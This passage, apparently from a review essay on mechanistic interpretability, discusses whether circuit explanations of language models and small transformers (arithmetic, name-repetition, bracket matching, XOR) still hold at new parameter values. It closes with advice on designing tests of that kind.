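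The correlation across models could arise because stronger models have both higher accuracy and more overlap. Comparing individual problems within each model avoids this difficulty. A model generally relied more on its circuit for digits in problems it got right than in those it got wrong. The circuit's contribution predicts failure better than success, because a small contribution almost always meant a wrong answer, while a large one made a right answer more likely but not certain.

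It wasn't always the best predictor. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about the same as the model's uncertainty about its next token. In Spanish, it accounted for 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues also say they can't connect the circuits to an algorithm. They identified units by comparing problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, which favours units that respond to the change from plus to minus. A unit that represents 44 the same way in both problems would get a score of zero, even if the calculation depends on it.

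Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. They found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

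Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the model activates the shared neurons, and that it doesn't need a separate circuit for each format. The 97% figure makes the transfer look like stronger evidence for a shared calculation than it is. They looked for shared neurons in layer 16 and above, and in Llama-3-8B a probe could read the answer by layer 19, so some of the copied activations may have already contained the finished answer. A harder test would be to copy only the activations from layers 16 to 18 and see whether the model completes the calculation.

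The neurons also didn't respond to exactly the same patterns in each format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into the types of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues described, such as responding to a range of results. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, though the types usually overlapped a good deal.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can have neurons that serve several formats and still fail in one format if problems in that format don't activate those neurons properly.

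### What would count as a change of algorithm?

By Geiger and colleagues' standard, a network still uses the same algorithm at a new setting if it has the same intermediate values and changing them has the same effects, even if different components now compute them. For example, Quirke and colleagues trained small addition networks that followed the same steps, though the heads that performed each step differed from network to network.

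The same algorithm may need a different circuit when the parameter changes. Adding a ninth column to a sum adds another carry to calculate, so a good explanation has to describe how the circuit grows with the length of the sum. The algorithm has changed only if the network calculates different intermediate values or combines them differently. Suppose that forcing a carry raises the next digit by one in three-digit sums, but nothing in the network has that effect in six-digit sums. The column method would then no longer be a correct explanation for the longer sums, however similar the two circuits look.

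Conversely, a circuit can keep all its parts while the explanation fails. Earlier researchers proposed that GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, removing any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) inserted "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. The proposed algorithm would remove both and have no answer, but the model still preferred Mary about 89% of the time.

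They also tested the circuit by itself and added a version in which Mary occurs three times. The table shows how far the score for Mary exceeded the score for John:

| Times Mary occurs | Full network | Circuit by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperforms the full network because of how researchers isolate it. They replace the signals outside the circuit with averages, which blocks the path from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads then detect only "John", so the circuit correctly suppresses "John", but for a reason that doesn't apply in the full network.

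The new circuits that Nainani and colleagues extracted for the changed sentences contained every component of the original, plus extra connections from the added words. They see this as a sign that the circuit is more general than expected. But the three-step description of what the circuit does was wrong for the new sentences, and neither the overlap nor the circuit's high scores would have shown this.

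### Simplified descriptions that stop matching

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplifications still match the network in new conditions.

To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, the first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find that bracket.

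Friedman and colleagues reduced the values that control the second layer's attention to four dimensions. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Grouping the values into clusters had a similar effect. Anyone who relied on these simplifications would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

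A different simplification made the network look more accurate than it was. The second layer usually puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so the simplified version attends only to the bracket that gets the most attention. It matched the original well until the brackets were nested more than ten deep. At those depths, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was right slightly more often. The original sometimes gave too much attention to other brackets at these depths, even when the bracket that got the most attention was the correct one.

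The first kind of simplification fails because it keeps only the features that vary most in the training data. One such feature was whether the depth was odd or even, which is often sufficient for simpler strings but can't distinguish depth 9 from depth 11. Fitting the simplification to data that include the new depths might help, but it could still drop a feature that accounts for little of the variation.

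The effect also depends on the task. In networks trained on Java code, one attention head seemed to copy earlier words. Simplifying that head left 75% of its predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

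An explanation might also predict what a network will do at a new value without describing how the network does it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same labels on the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules give different labels to a string like "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not properly nested.

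All the networks got at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, most followed one rule or the other, but a few appeared to look only at the first symbol. That shortcut would give only 75% accuracy on the training data, so these networks must have used something better there and applied the shortcut only to unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This held among both two-layer and three-layer networks, so it wasn't just an effect of depth.

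To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy under the rule fell in networks where a head consistently attended to the violations. But it rose in networks with the more common kind of head, which attended to violations only if the string ended with too many closing brackets, and to the other positions if it did not. Heads of this second kind had been working against the nesting rule, even though they predicted it.

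In a second experiment, 79 networks learned to turn English statements into questions. Again, an attention pattern predicted which of two rules a network would use on new sentences, but removing the pattern made almost no difference.

Such correlations can be useful even when they aren't causal. But to establish them, researchers had to train many networks and check how they behaved on new inputs, which is rarely possible with large language models. In the price-comparison experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues, by contrast, internal values with a known causal role gave the better predictions.

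Causal tests on familiar inputs can also fail to predict effects on new ones. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A network may have backup mechanisms that make a component look unnecessary on familiar inputs but don't work on new ones.

### How much ambiguity does a new value remove?

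Méloux and colleagues found large numbers of circuits and interpretations for a network that computes XOR. They got a similar result when they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might be. For both algorithms, whenever the researchers changed an intermediate value and the corresponding activations in the network, the algorithm's output still matched the network's. Each algorithm also fitted in several places.

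XOR has only four possible inputs, so the researchers already knew the network's behaviour completely and had no further cases to try. A task family provides more. Three different rules all agree with XOR when there are two inputs, but disagree when there are three:

| Inputs | Exactly one 1 | Inputs not all the same | Odd number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
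| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a network can accept three inputs, two well-chosen cases are enough to tell the three rules apart. The case 1, 0, 0 doesn't help because all three rules give the same answer for it.

Increasing the number of inputs can't distinguish algorithms that always give the same output. To find out whether the number of 1s is odd, a network could combine the first two of three inputs and then include the third, or combine the last two and then include the first. Both methods are always correct, so only an intervention could distinguish them, such as changing the result for the first pair without changing the inputs.

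Testing a new parameter value therefore helps most in deciding which rule a network follows, less in deciding which steps it uses, and hardly at all in deciding which of several redundant routes is "the" circuit. Researchers can also repeat their interventions at the new value. Two explanations that passed every intervention at one length may not both pass at the next, but the new tests won't necessarily leave only one.

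Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a unique explanation. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, several explanations may be equally good if they give the same results in the cases that matter. Testing them on new parameter values is a direct way to check this. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same answer.

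### Designing a sound test

Suppose we want to know whether Gemma-2-2b adds in the same way whether the longer number comes first or second. We need a rival explanation before we start, because most results would fit a vague claim that the model "really adds". The main hypothesis could be that it matches the digits by column and carries in both cases. The rival could be that it does this only when the longer number comes first, and otherwise estimates part of the answer from the numbers' sizes. The test should use sums for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

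We should also write down the predictions in advance, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did for the Collatz step, including how large an effect would count against each explanation. Otherwise, we could report one family of circuits or five, depending on the threshold we chose after seeing the data.

Swapping the two numbers in an addition problem is a good way to control for difficulty, because 4,815,162 + 39 and 39 + 4,815,162 have the same carries and the same answer. Comparing problems of different lengths is harder, because accuracy can fall even when the model's procedure and its error rate per digit stay the same. A model that gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently, gets about 90% of five-digit answers completely right but only about 83% of nine-digit answers.

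If a new parameter value also requires a new way of writing the problem, a failure may come from the notation rather than the value. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B got 21% of their multiplication problems right when they were written in symbols and 73% when they were written as Python code. Researchers can check for this effect by changing the notation while keeping the original value.

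We then have to repeat the causal checks at the new value. In 4,815,162 + 39 = 4,815,201, a carry from the tens turns the hundreds digit from 1 into 2. With the longer number first, we could look for activations that represent this carry and replace them with those from 4,815,132 + 39, where the tens don't carry. The model should then answer 4,815,101. If the model also uses the column method in the other order, some part of it should have the same effect there, though it may be a different part. A stronger test would be to copy the carry from one order into the other. If that also changed the answer as predicted, the two orders would very probably share a representation of the carry, even if the rest of their circuits differed.

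We should make these changes in the full network as well as in the isolated circuit, because the GPT-2 circuit did better on its own for the wrong reason. Probes alone would not be enough, as the base-digit networks showed. Extracting the circuit several times at each value would show how much the circuits vary by chance. The explanation should also predict the model's mistakes. For instance, if Gemma answers 4,815,101 to 39 + 4,815,162, the hypothesis implies that the carry is missing from its activations or fails to reach the hundreds digit, and we can check which.
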